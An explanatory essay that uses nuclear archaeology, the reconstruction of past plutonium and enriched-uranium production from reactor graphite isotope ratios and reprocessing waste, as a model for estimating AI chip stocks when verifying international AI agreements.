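# Nuclear Archaeology as a Model for Late Reconstruction of AI Compute Stocks

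## The problem of counting a stock after the fact

Nuclear archaeology reconstructs a state's past production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. It uses old records and physical remains, such as the core of a shut-down reactor or the waste of an enrichment plant. Research in the field began in about 1990, when the United States and Russia were agreeing to cut their arsenals and several smaller states were giving up weapons programmes. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, gave its purpose as "to retrospectively document all nuclear weapons activities", above all the production and later fate of fissile material, so that disarmament could start from figures outsiders had some way to check.

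The same difficulty has arisen more recently with AI chips, which are data-centre processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. The largest AI systems need many thousands of these chips, and some researchers want governments to be able to agree on limits to AI development and enforce them by controlling the chips. Any such agreement would start with a compute stock (the AI chips in existence, or held by one party, at a given date) that companies had been buying, moving and scrapping for years without inspection. Late reconstruction, for chips as for plutonium, means estimating a stock years after its owners built it up, without continuous monitoring in between.

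### Correctness and completeness

A state that joins the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The agency then checks this first, or baseline, declaration for correctness and completeness, as Göttsche (2024) explains in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories*. A declaration is correct if the declared items are as stated, for example if a can declared to hold two kilograms of plutonium does hold that much. It is complete if the state has left nothing out.

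Checking that a declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the state has told the inspectors where to look. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they count items, tip cans to test the weight, use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. These checks don't directly reveal an undeclared can in another building. A more detailed declaration helps somewhat. If a state gives only a national total, an outsider has to know about many of its sites to catch a lie, whereas if it gives a figure for each site, a single visit could expose a false one. But the state can still hide a site by omitting it and giving accurate figures for the rest.

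Fetter wondered whether a nation might keep back enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case", and whether the mere fear of this might hold up disarmament. The current example in 1993 was North Korea, which said it had run its reactor only at low power and had never refuelled it, but some Western intelligence analysts thought it had already made a significant quantity of plutonium.

Inspectors can look for a hidden building with satellites, informants and tips from intelligence agencies. They can also use nuclear archaeology to help work out how much material there should be, then check whether the state has shown them that much.

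### The balance equation

The arithmetic is the same for any stock that somebody builds up over time:

stock = production + receipts − losses − use − shipments

Receipts and shipments are transfers in and out. Losses include material that went into waste or stuck in a plant's pipes, and use includes what a state detonated in weapons tests. The right-hand side gives the stock that should exist according to the records. Inspectors compare it with the stock they can measure, and the gap is the inventory difference.

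Suppose a state has made about 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and that experts can reconstruct this figure with a standard error of 50 kilograms. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Kilograms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1,000 | 50 |
| Losses and use | 200 | 20 |
| Expected stock | 800 | 54 |
| Stock shown to inspectors | 780 | 4 |
| Inventory difference | 20 | 54 |

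Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 50 and 20 kilograms give a combined error of 54 kilograms. The difference of 20 kilograms might be a hidden store, or it might equally be the result of overestimating production by 2 percent. At two standard errors, the inspectors can say only that the hidden amount is between zero and 128 kilograms. Göttsche estimates that a moderately sophisticated weapon contains 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium, so the hidden amount could be enough for anywhere from no weapons to more than thirty.

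Even if the inspectors weighed the declared 780 kilograms perfectly, the error on the difference would still round to 54 kilograms, because nearly all of it comes from estimating past production. Inspectors never weigh the undeclared stock itself. They estimate it by subtracting one large number, the declared stock, from another, the estimated total production. The problem is worse for larger programs, since the error tends to grow with total production while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Even the United States, accounting for its own holdings, had 2.4 tons less plutonium in 2009 than its records implied. That is enough for hundreds of weapons, and Göttsche notes that it is unclear whether the missing material ever existed.

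A cheat can work on either side of the equation. Understating production is the obvious method, but overstating losses does just as well.

The same equation works for chips with some changes. Running a chip does not consume it, so the equation needs no term for use. Losses are chips that have failed or been scrapped, and a false entry here could also conceal a hidden stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), addresses this by treating broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty's body has coordinated certification of their destruction.

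### Making plutonium and enriched uranium

A reactor makes plutonium from uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium (isotopes are forms of one element that differ in mass). When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 with a half-life of 24 minutes. Neptunium-239 then decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.4 days. The neutrons come from the fission, or splitting, of a rarer isotope, uranium-235. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons. When the reactor runs steadily, one of them causes the next fission, about 0.4 are lost to absorption without fission, and about one is left to make plutonium.

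Fetter's rule of thumb is one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. A reactor running at 100 megawatts for 300 days would make about 30 kilograms, which the operators must then separate from the spent fuel by chemical reprocessing. A reactor's total output depends on how long it ran and at what power, and inspectors can't determine either from the plant's design. A state that had removed and hidden one load of fuel could record the reactor's whole history as a single run on the original load. But neutrons also alter the permanent parts of the core, and inspectors can measure those changes.

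Enrichment poses a different problem. Natural uranium contains only 0.711 percent uranium-235. An enrichment plant, now usually a hall of gas centrifuges, takes in natural uranium as feed and separates it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, and most reactor fuel contains only a few percent. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 percent or more, and about 93 percent in weapons. Each stage raises the concentration only slightly, so operators connect many stages in series, and they can rearrange the same centrifuges to make either LEU or HEU.

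By Fetter's figures, 1,000 kilograms of tails at 0.2 percent could be left over from making either 220 kilograms of 3 percent reactor fuel or 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade HEU. Inspectors could not tell which from the amount of tails alone. A state could therefore hide its HEU by claiming to have made the amount of LEU that would have required the same feed and enrichment effort, and inspectors who suspected this would have to examine the detailed isotopic composition of the tails.

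### From foundry to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, and a foundry makes the logic circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging step called CoWoS.

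These inputs differ in how closely they track AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), that the four designers take 80 to 85 percent of the CoWoS packaging supply but used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones and personal computers also need these wafers, so packaging and memory are better guides to how many AI chips were made.

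The finished packages go into servers, often at another company. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers, and the goods ship as modules, subsystems or entire racks. Installation in a data centre can take weeks or months more. A chip may pass through the accounts of several firms in several countries before it is used, so the first firm's record of a sale does not establish when, or even where, the chip entered service.

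Chips also differ greatly in speed, so analysts often count computing capacity instead of chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit speed. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

A state that made plutonium for weapons usually made it at home, in plants whose logbooks it controlled. Most states that hold AI chips, by contrast, bought them abroad, so their stock enters the balance equation under receipts. Foreign suppliers therefore hold some of the evidence about its size, and they have no obvious reason to protect the buyer's secrets. China is an important exception because it has chips of its own design as well as imported ones, some of them smuggled.

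### Why an agreement on AI might need a baseline

The case for counting chips rests on mistrust between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. They divide verification into checking the declared uses of large-scale computing and ruling out undeclared ones, including hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium, which includes knowing reliably where the chips are.

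An accurate baseline matters because later monitoring can preserve the first count but not correct it. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where items have been. An intact seal lets inspectors carry forward last year's figure, along with any error in it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing chips to enter a control regime through declarations when the agreement begins. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start.

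Their paper includes a rough subtraction of the kind described above. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (The paper gives these figures in chips, but they are probably H100e.) Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million with no known owner. They take this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the total of 20.2 million is right. If the true figure were 5 percent higher, there would be another million chips to look for.

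Proposals for the first count vary in how demanding they are. Scher and colleagues' draft would give governments 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate the chip clusters it covers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a census based on chip-makers' records and any government registries. They are fairly hopeful that it could reduce the unaccounted computing power to the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have governments start tracking chips immediately, because those already in use lack sophisticated mechanisms for reporting their own location. Tracking chips before an agreement would also reduce how much has to be reconstructed afterwards.

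It is unclear how long an error in the baseline would matter. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nearly all of a store hidden in 1970 would still remain. Chips wear out and fall behind newer models, so a hidden cluster should lose much of its value within a decade. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so an old cluster may become able to do something it could not do when its owner hid it.

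### Three questions and a claim

Reconstructing a stock of nuclear material or AI chips means establishing how much was made, where it is now and what it was used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) similarly separates how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Even with an exact production total, investigators would need separate evidence to locate the chips, and further evidence to establish whether they had been used to train a forbidden model.

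In the nuclear case, the first and third questions are more closely linked. How a state ran a reactor or an enrichment plant determined what the facility produced, so evidence of operation is also evidence of production. For chips the two questions are separate, because the factory determines how many chips are made and the owner's later computations don't change that number.

Baker gives some reasons to believe that a late count of AI chips would be much less accurate than one of fissile material. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track, and centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that have no obvious counterpart in AI. But Baker points out that the supply chain for high-end chips is far more concentrated than the nuclear one. Chips are also separate manufactured objects, and a commercial seller normally knows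 how many it has sold, whereas early plutonium producers often estimated how much they had made.

The nuclear standard is also less exacting than its reputation might suggest. Göttsche takes a very rough estimate that North Korea has 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of HEU, with errors of up to 10 and 20 percent respectively, and calculates an uncertainty of around seven warheads. Whether that is precise enough depends on how many hidden warheads would alter the military balance. For chips, the acceptable error would depend on the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, whereas an agreement aimed only at the largest training runs might tolerate tens of thousands of missing chips. A count far too inaccurate for the draft could therefore still be adequate for the narrower agreement.

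## Plutonium evidence in reactor cores and reprocessing waste

Operators of a plutonium-production reactor replace its fuel often, because the plutonium forms there, but they leave most of the surrounding core in place. The most common type holds its fuel in a thousand or more channels through a large stack of graphite. The graphite is the moderator, which slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause fission or turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Some neutrons alter the nuclei of impurity atoms in the graphite. These neutrons come from the same fissions as the ones that make plutonium, so the alteration increases with plutonium output. Inspectors can measure the alteration to estimate how much plutonium a reactor made over its whole life, including plutonium in fuel removed decades ago.

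Investigators need to know the neutron fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through a unit area of material over its life. Fetter estimates that a production reactor run for 40 years at half its capacity would reach roughly 10²² to 10²³ neutrons per square centimetre. One run for a single production cycle would reach about a hundredth of that, so a state that had irradiated dozens of loads of fuel could hardly claim to have irradiated only one.

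### Choosing an isotope to measure

Fetter proposed measuring radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in the permanent parts of the core. A useful isotope had to meet five criteria:

1. Its half-life is at least 100 years, so that little of it has decayed, whether the neutrons made it early or late in the reactor's life.
2. It hardly exists in nature, so that nearly all of it must have come from the reactor.
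3. It is not a noble gas, because these often escape from solid materials.
4. It is not a fission product, an actinide (uranium and similar heavy elements) or a decay product of either, because leaking fuel could have contaminated the sample with these.
5. Slow neutrons produce it from an isotope that occurs naturally.

Of the 67 isotopes that meet the first two criteria, only ten meet the other three. The parent element must also be present in the graphite or metal of the core, which rules out several more.

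Nitrogen impurities make carbon-14 an unreliable choice, even though it meets the criteria and graphite is almost pure carbon. Neutrons make carbon-14 from carbon-13, which is about 1 percent of natural carbon, but they make it far more readily from nitrogen. Only 8 parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as all the carbon-13 does, and graphite from the original reactors at Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State, contained 10 to 100 parts per million. The nitrogen content also changes while the reactor operates, so inspectors can't correct for it by measuring what is there now.

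For graphite, Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59. For steel, the best candidates were two isotopes of nickel, with mass numbers 59 and 63. The calculation for calcium is simple. If N_x is the number of parent atoms, N_y the number of product atoms, σ the cross section (the effective target area that each parent nucleus presents to a neutron) and Φ the fluence, then

N_y ≈ N_x σ Φ

Calcium-40 makes up 97 percent of natural calcium and has a neutron-capture cross section of 0.41 barn (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Multiplying this by a fluence of 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre gives 0.00041, so about 4 in every 10,000 calcium-40 atoms have become calcium-41. Graphite with one part per million of calcium would then contain about 0.4 parts per billion of calcium-41, a concentration that mass spectrometers could already measure in 1993. Inspectors would divide the measured fraction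 of calcium-41 by the cross section to get the fluence.

The approximation holds only while neutrons have converted a small fraction of the parent atoms and destroyed little of the product. Calcium-41 absorbs neutrons too, with a cross section of about 4 barns. Allowing for both effects, and ignoring radioactive decay, the formula becomes

N_y = N_x × σ_x/(σ_y − σ_x) × (e^(−σ_xΦ) − e^(−σ_yΦ))

where σ_x and σ_y are the cross sections of parent and product, and N_x is now the number of parent atoms at the start. The two formulas agree to within about 2 percent at 10²² neutrons per square centimetre. At 10²³ the simple one gives a quarter too much calcium-41.

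Fetter expected the method to estimate a reactor's plutonium output to within about 10 percent. Laboratories could measure the isotopes and cross sections to within a few percent, and most of the remaining error would come from gaps in the operating record, the reactor design and the computer model. Fetter conceded that 10 percent might seem optimistic, but noted that the inspected state would supply the details of design and operation.

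### The graphite isotope ratio method

In 1992 the US Department of Energy began a research programme on nuclear archaeology at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, next to the Hanford site. Early ideas included epidemiology and economic estimates, but by the second year most of the money was going to work on graphite. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) explains that all 13 Russian reactors that had made plutonium for weapons were graphite-moderated. Outsiders knew very little about the reactors' output. One Russian specialist, Anatoli Diakov, published estimates of 125 and 150 tons within a few weeks of each other.

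The graphite isotope ratio method (GIRM) estimates a reactor's lifetime plutonium output from isotope ratios of trace impurities in its graphite. Measuring concentrations alone would not work well, because the purity of reactor graphite varies enormously. Samples of several Hanford grades contained from 0.13 to 210 parts per million of calcium. An inspector who found only a little of some isotope could not tell whether the fluence was low or the graphite was very pure to begin with. The ratio between two isotopes of one element avoids this problem because it has its natural value before irradiation, however much of the element is present, so neutrons must have caused any later change. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, adds that this makes the method resistant to tampering, because only irradiation produces the right changes.

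**Choosing the ratio.** The best element depends on the fluence. Boron suits reactors that have run little, because boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and boron-11 hardly at all. The ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 therefore falls roughly exponentially from its natural value of about 0.25:

R = R₀ e^(−σΦ)

In one simulation of North Korea's graphite reactor, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls to 0.04 at a fluence of 1.46 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre. At that rate, about another 5.5 × 10²⁰ would halve the ratio again, and by 10²² practically no boron-10 would be left to measure. For reactors with long lives, analysts use titanium-48, which absorbs neutrons much more slowly and becomes titanium-49. Lithium works at low to intermediate fluence, and uranium and plutonium ratios work across the whole range. Measuring more than one element generally reduces the error.

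A core can have up to 2,000 fuel channels, each about six metres long. To sample the graphite, technicians lower a cutting machine into a channel and extract plugs about one centimetre wide and two long, recording the position of each. They then clean each plug's surface, for instance by blasting it with carbon dioxide beads. This is necessary because failed fuel may have left uranium and plutonium on the channel wall, and boron and lithium contamination is everywhere.

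The laboratory measures the isotope ratios by mass spectrometry. For the elements it studied first, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory needed as little as 100 nanograms and measured the ratios to within a few tenths of a percent to one percent, an error that is small compared with the method's others.

**Estimating the plutonium at each point.** Analysts build a computer model of one fuel channel and the graphite around it, using the reactor's dimensions and materials. The model yields a curve relating each isotope ratio to the plutonium made in the adjacent fuel, in grams per centimetre of fuel length. In Gesh's example from BEPO, an early British research reactor, boron and uranium ratios at one location both indicated about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre. The corresponding fluence agreed with the published peak value for that core.

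Analysts can't sample every channel, so they fit a smooth three-dimensional surface through the local estimates and sum the plutonium under it. This works well for graphite reactors because neutrons travel a long way through graphite between collisions, so the fluence changes gradually from place to place. *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium* (Heasler, Burr and colleagues, 2006) combines the shape predicted by a whole-reactor model with more general mathematical functions, which lets the measurements correct the model where the two disagree.

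### How accurate the method has proved

The main trial took place between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd in Wales, on a gas-cooled power reactor that was starting to be decommissioned. The American team obtained 90 graphite samples and relied largely on titanium. It estimated that the reactor had produced 3.63 tons of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 percent, or about 190 kilograms. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, the team did not know what output the operator, Nuclear Electric, had declared. The estimate was within 0.3 percent of the declared figure.

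The agreement is impressive but also somewhat lucky. If the standard error was 5.2 percent, a result this close would turn up only about one time in twenty. The analysts may have overestimated their error, but one trial isn't enough to tell. They also had to use special statistical techniques to correct a bias in the measurements, because the graphite contained so little titanium. The Trawsfynydd test also had an honest and helpful operator. Nuclear Electric withheld the plutonium total, but it supplied the operating conditions, the reactor and fuel design, and its fuel management history.

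Wood and colleagues report two calculations of how much such help reduces the error. The first assumes a generic production reactor, about 30 samples, one indicator element and very little knowledge of how the reactor ran. The graphite temperature, for example, could be anywhere in a 400-degree Celsius range. The second assumes what inspectors could realistically expect to know about the Russian reactors. The contributions to the standard error, in percent, are as follows.

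| Source of error | Operation poorly known | Operation fairly well known |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cross sections | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Graphite temperature | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Planned burnup of the fuel | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Fuel enrichment | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Coolant temperature | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Fuel temperature | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Combined | 6.5 | 2.6 |

Burnup is the energy extracted from each kilogram of fuel before it leaves the reactor. It affects the estimate because plutonium in the fuel also absorbs neutrons. The longer a load of fuel stays in the core, the more of its plutonium the neutrons destroy. Ten short irradiations and two long ones could therefore leave the same fluence in the graphite but yield different amounts of plutonium.

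Heasler and colleagues' error analysis, which simulated the whole procedure for a specific reactor, was even more optimistic. It found an error of 1.6 percent, according to Jung and Göttsche (2022) in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*. The largest errors came from imperfect knowledge of the reactor, especially the radius of the fuel rods, the fuel temperature and the density of the graphite. Random measurement errors and contamination typically had about a tenth of the effect. An authentic drawing of the fuel might therefore improve accuracy far more than a better mass spectrometer would.

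Jung and Göttsche argue that such figures leave out some sources of error. They simulated North Korea's graphite reactor twice with the same hypothetical boron measurement, varying only how precisely inspectors knew the burnup. When inspectors knew it was between 0.3 and 0.5 megawatt-days per kilogram, the estimated plutonium output was 57 to 62 kilograms. When they knew only that it was between 0.2 and 1.3, the estimate widened to 51 to 62 kilograms. Jung and Göttsche put the uncertainty at 3.4 percent in the first case and 8.4 percent in the second. These are 95 percent ranges, so half of each is roughly comparable to the standard errors above. The ranges also cover only some of the possible errors and leave out variation in neutron flux across the core.

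Most of this work suggests that Fetter's 10 percent was too cautious for an intact graphite reactor with a cooperative operator, where a standard error of 2 to 5 percent seems achievable. Fetter did not specify whether the 10 percent was one standard error or an outer limit. The evidence for errors below 2 percent is weaker because it comes only from simulation. If the operator has lost or made up the fuel history, the standard error is closer to 7 percent, and two standard errors would exceed Fetter's figure.

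Adding up estimates from several reactors could reduce the percentage error, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Wood and colleagues calculate that 13 independent estimates, each with a standard error of 5 percent, would give a total with a standard error of about 1.4 percent. They expect separate graphite measurements to make the estimates largely, though not fully, independent, but their own table suggests otherwise. When inspectors know the operating conditions fairly well, nearly all the remaining error comes from nuclear cross sections, and an error in a cross section shifts every estimate that relies on it in the same direction. If all 13 estimates used the same nuclear data, the error in the total would remain near 2.4 percent. For a total of 125 tons, that would be 3 tons, far less than the 25-ton difference between Diakov's two estimates.

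Measurements of a reactor core estimate how much plutonium formed in the fuel, but reprocessing plants never recover all of it. Hanford recovered roughly 95 to 99 percent, depending on the process and the batch. Wood and colleagues treat the resulting uncertainty of 1 to 2 percent as a practical minimum, so even a perfect estimate of production would leave the separated stock uncertain by that much.

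The Russian reactors would also have posed practical difficulties. Their operators had replaced the graphite sleeves that lined the fuel channels, so a sample from a sleeve would show only part of the lifetime fluence. Some cores had flooded, and water can bring in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make the graphite look less irradiated than it was. In a few cases fuel had melted into the graphite. Wood and colleagues thought analysts could work around these problems by sampling deeper or elsewhere. Russian specialists at a 2001 meeting in Moscow were generally positive about the method, but Russia's plutonium total remained a state secret.

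Tests have continued on a modest scale. Reid, Morgan and colleagues (1999), in *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report*, used a test irradiation to show that uranium works as an indicator for low fluence. The United States held a joint exercise with Canada in 2021, and in 2022 it held another with Britain to extract graphite from a shut-down reactor. But Göttsche found no mention of nuclear archaeology in any government's declaration of its fissile material. GIRM has passed one full-scale blind trial, with a cooperative operator, but it has not been tested in a state that is trying to deceive inspectors.

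### Heavy water, tritium and missing cores

Some states made their plutonium in reactors moderated by heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The five production reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina were of this type, as was India's CIRUS reactor. Because the moderator is liquid, there are no solid blocks to sample, and inspectors would have to sample the permanent metal parts instead. Gasner and Glaser (2011) adapted the ratio method to these reactors in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*. Titanium is again a suitable indicator because it is an impurity in the zirconium and aluminium alloys used for the tubes around the fuel. In *Isotope Ratio Method Analysis of the Ford Nuclear Reactor*, Cliff, Frank and colleagues (2005) applied the method to a research reactor at the University of Michigan.

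Jung and Göttsche also simulated a heavy-water reactor based on the Canadian CANDU design and run at low burnup, as if for a weapons programme. When burnup was poorly known, they estimated lifetime plutonium output at 8.4 to 10.3 tons, an uncertainty of about 10 percent. Better knowledge of burnup narrowed the range to 8.9 to 10.2 tons, or about 7 percent. These percentages are similar to those for North Korea's small reactor, but here they amount to more than half a ton either way.

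Better measurement of the fluence won't show whether a heavy-water reactor made plutonium or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that weapons designers use to increase explosive yield. The reactor's spare neutrons can make plutonium from uranium-238 or tritium from lithium-6, and the metal around the fuel receives much the same fluence in either case. A state could therefore declare that a reactor had spent ten years making tritium when it had been making plutonium. Fetter concluded that inspectors could check only whether the declared amounts of the two, taken together, were consistent with the fluence. Jung and Göttsche cite *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser, 2018) as a sign that a variant of the ratio method may be able to tell the two apart, at least to some extent.

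Dismantling a core preserves the isotope ratios but can destroy the information about where each piece came from. Position matters because the fluence is much higher in the middle of a reactor than at its edges. If it varies along a channel like half a cosine wave, peaking in the middle and falling to zero at both ends, the average is 64 percent of the peak, but a single loose block could have received anything from almost nothing to the full amount. Inspectors who did not know the original positions could not fit the three-dimensional surface on which the total depends. If they had every block, they could in principle average measurements from a random sample, but they would first need to be sure that nobody had removed the most irradiated blocks. Wood and colleagues found Russia's plans to keep its old cores intact reassuring. Elsewhere, the reactor may be gone by the time inspectors arrive,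 and they would have to look for evidence in the reprocessing waste.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The fission products remain in a highly radioactive liquid, along with traces of unrecovered plutonium. States usually store this waste for decades, and it often outlasts the reactor and the plant.

In its initial declaration to the IAEA in 1992, North Korea said it had carried out a single reprocessing campaign, in 1990, on some damaged fuel rods from its graphite reactor at Yongbyon. It said the campaign had yielded 84 grams of plutonium (some accounts give about 90) and that all the other rods from the first load were still in the reactor. Inspectors found that the plutonium North Korea presented to them was 2.4 percent plutonium-240, while the plutonium in waste samples was about 2.25 percent plutonium-240.

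That small difference was enough to discredit the declaration. Plutonium-240 forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its share rises with burnup. Chemical reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but not its isotopes from one another. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same rods in the same reprocessing campaign, they should have had the same isotopic composition. Some of the waste must therefore have come from other fuel with a lower burnup. The IAEA's samples also indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991 (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013, *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*).

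The agency concluded that North Korea had separated additional plutonium, in kilogram quantities, but could not determine how much. The reactor had shut down for 70 days in 1989, long enough for the operators to replace the whole core. Christensen and colleagues calculate that a full core would have contained 8.8 kilograms of plutonium. Fetter's rule of one gram per megawatt-day gives about 10 kilograms for the same fuel (50 tons at 200 megawatt-days per ton). Others put the possible total as high as 14 kilograms. A smaller, Soviet-supplied research reactor may also have contributed, though a former IAEA official thought it could have made about a kilogram at most.

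The isotope ratio could not narrow this range, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there had been one undeclared campaign, each campaign left the same fraction of its plutonium in the waste, and the two wastes mixed completely. Suppose also that the declared 84 grams contain 2.4 percent plutonium-240 and the mixture contains exactly 2.25 percent. Very different amounts of hidden plutonium would then fit the measurement, depending on its percentage of plutonium-240.

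| Undeclared plutonium | Plutonium-240 content needed to match the waste |
|---|---|
| 84 grams | 2.100 percent |
| 756 grams | 2.233 percent |
| 8.8 kilograms | 2.249 percent |

The last two rows differ more than tenfold in quantity but by less than 0.02 percentage points in composition. Inspectors had no sample of the hidden plutonium, so they could not tell which row was correct. Even with a sample, they would have needed to measure both the sample and the waste extremely precisely.

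The fuel still in the reactor could have settled the matter. Rods from the centre and the edge would show the burnup of eight years' operation if this was the original load, as North Korea claimed, and less if it was a replacement. Inspectors planned to measure the gamma radiation of rods taken from known positions. In the spring of 1994, before any agreement on how to do this, the North Koreans began unloading the core very quickly, apparently mixing up the rods deliberately. The rods survived, but the record of their positions was lost, as with a dismantled graphite core. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, declared that the agency's ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded".

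Christensen and colleagues argue that measuring antineutrinos instead would have exposed a second core. Fission products emit these particles, which no practical shielding can stop, and a detector weighing several tons can register a few of them from outside the reactor building. The detector measures the reactor's power and the burnup of its fuel separately, and the two readings would no longer match if someone had exchanged the fuel. Such detectors could in principle also find buried reprocessing waste, mainly through the decay of strontium-90, ruthenium-106 and cerium-144. This would be of limited help to an inspector who arrived very late, because strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years, but ruthenium-106 and cerium-144 have half-lives of about a year or less and would be practically gone after a decade.

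### Reconstructing campaigns from waste

The IAEA measured only a few isotopes in the North Korean waste, but reprocessing waste contains dozens that could be informative about different parts of its history. Stable fission products such as molybdenum-95 accumulate with burnup. Radioactive ones such as caesium-137 and europium-154 also accumulate, but then decay at different rates, so their proportions depend on how long ago the fuel left the reactor. With enough isotopes, analysts can try to recover the burnup and age of each campaign even after the wastes have mixed in one tank.

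Göttsche describes a simulated example in which a state declares one campaign from 10 years ago, with a burnup of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram. It conceals another from 30 years ago, which had a burnup of 0.8 and produced plutonium better suited to weapons. The wastes share a tank in proportions of 40 to 60. The analysts have measurements of five isotopes, each with an error of 5 percent, and must find five unknowns: the two burnups, the two ages and the mixing ratio. Using a Bayesian method, they start with a range of histories they consider possible, simulate the waste each would have produced, and give more weight to histories whose simulated waste is close to the measurements. After 40,000 repetitions, they recovered all five values correctly.

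They then reran the analysis, treating the state's account of its declared campaign as roughly true, which reduced the uncertainty about the undeclared campaign by 30 to 50 percent. A partly honest declaration can therefore help inspectors find what it omits, because they can subtract the declared campaign from the mixture with more confidence. A weakness of this technique is that the account of the declared campaign may also be false.

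A larger set of simulations gave more mixed results. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) first tested 600 simulated samples, each from a single batch of fuel. The method identified the type of reactor correctly in all but two cases, and in 573 it also recovered the burnup, age, initial enrichment and power density. They then tried mixtures of two batches from a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor. The method usually succeeded when at least one batch had a high burnup, as is normal in electricity generation, but mostly failed when both had a low burnup.

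This is unfortunate for arms control, because weapons programmes aim for low burnup. It also seems to contradict Göttsche's example, in which both burnups were low, but that problem was probably easier. The analysts in that example assumed that the burnup was no higher than 3 megawatt-days per kilogram, whereas Jung and colleagues allowed anything up to 50 and assumed measurement errors of 10 percent instead of 5. Inspectors who knew that a plant had handled only fuel from a production reactor could reasonably adopt the narrower range, and might then do better than the 2024 results suggest.

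Both studies, however, tested the method on hypothetical waste. Jung and colleagues generated their test samples with the same mathematical models they used to interpret them, so any error in the models would have gone unnoticed. Real tanks may contain waste from dozens of campaigns, and the contents don't always mix well. Göttsche quotes an American study of old waste tanks that describes sludge and solids trapped where direct sampling is hardly practical. European states generally keep such waste in a different chemical form that is easier to measure.

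Even a perfect reconstruction of burnups and ages would not show how much plutonium was produced. A cupful of waste has the same isotopic composition whether it came from one ton of fuel or a thousand. To calculate the total, inspectors would need to know how much waste the plant produced, measure the fission products in all of it, and be sure that the state had not hidden a tank. The Pacific Northwest programme examined by-products of fuel fabrication and waste processing at Hanford and found only a weak correlation with cumulative plutonium output.

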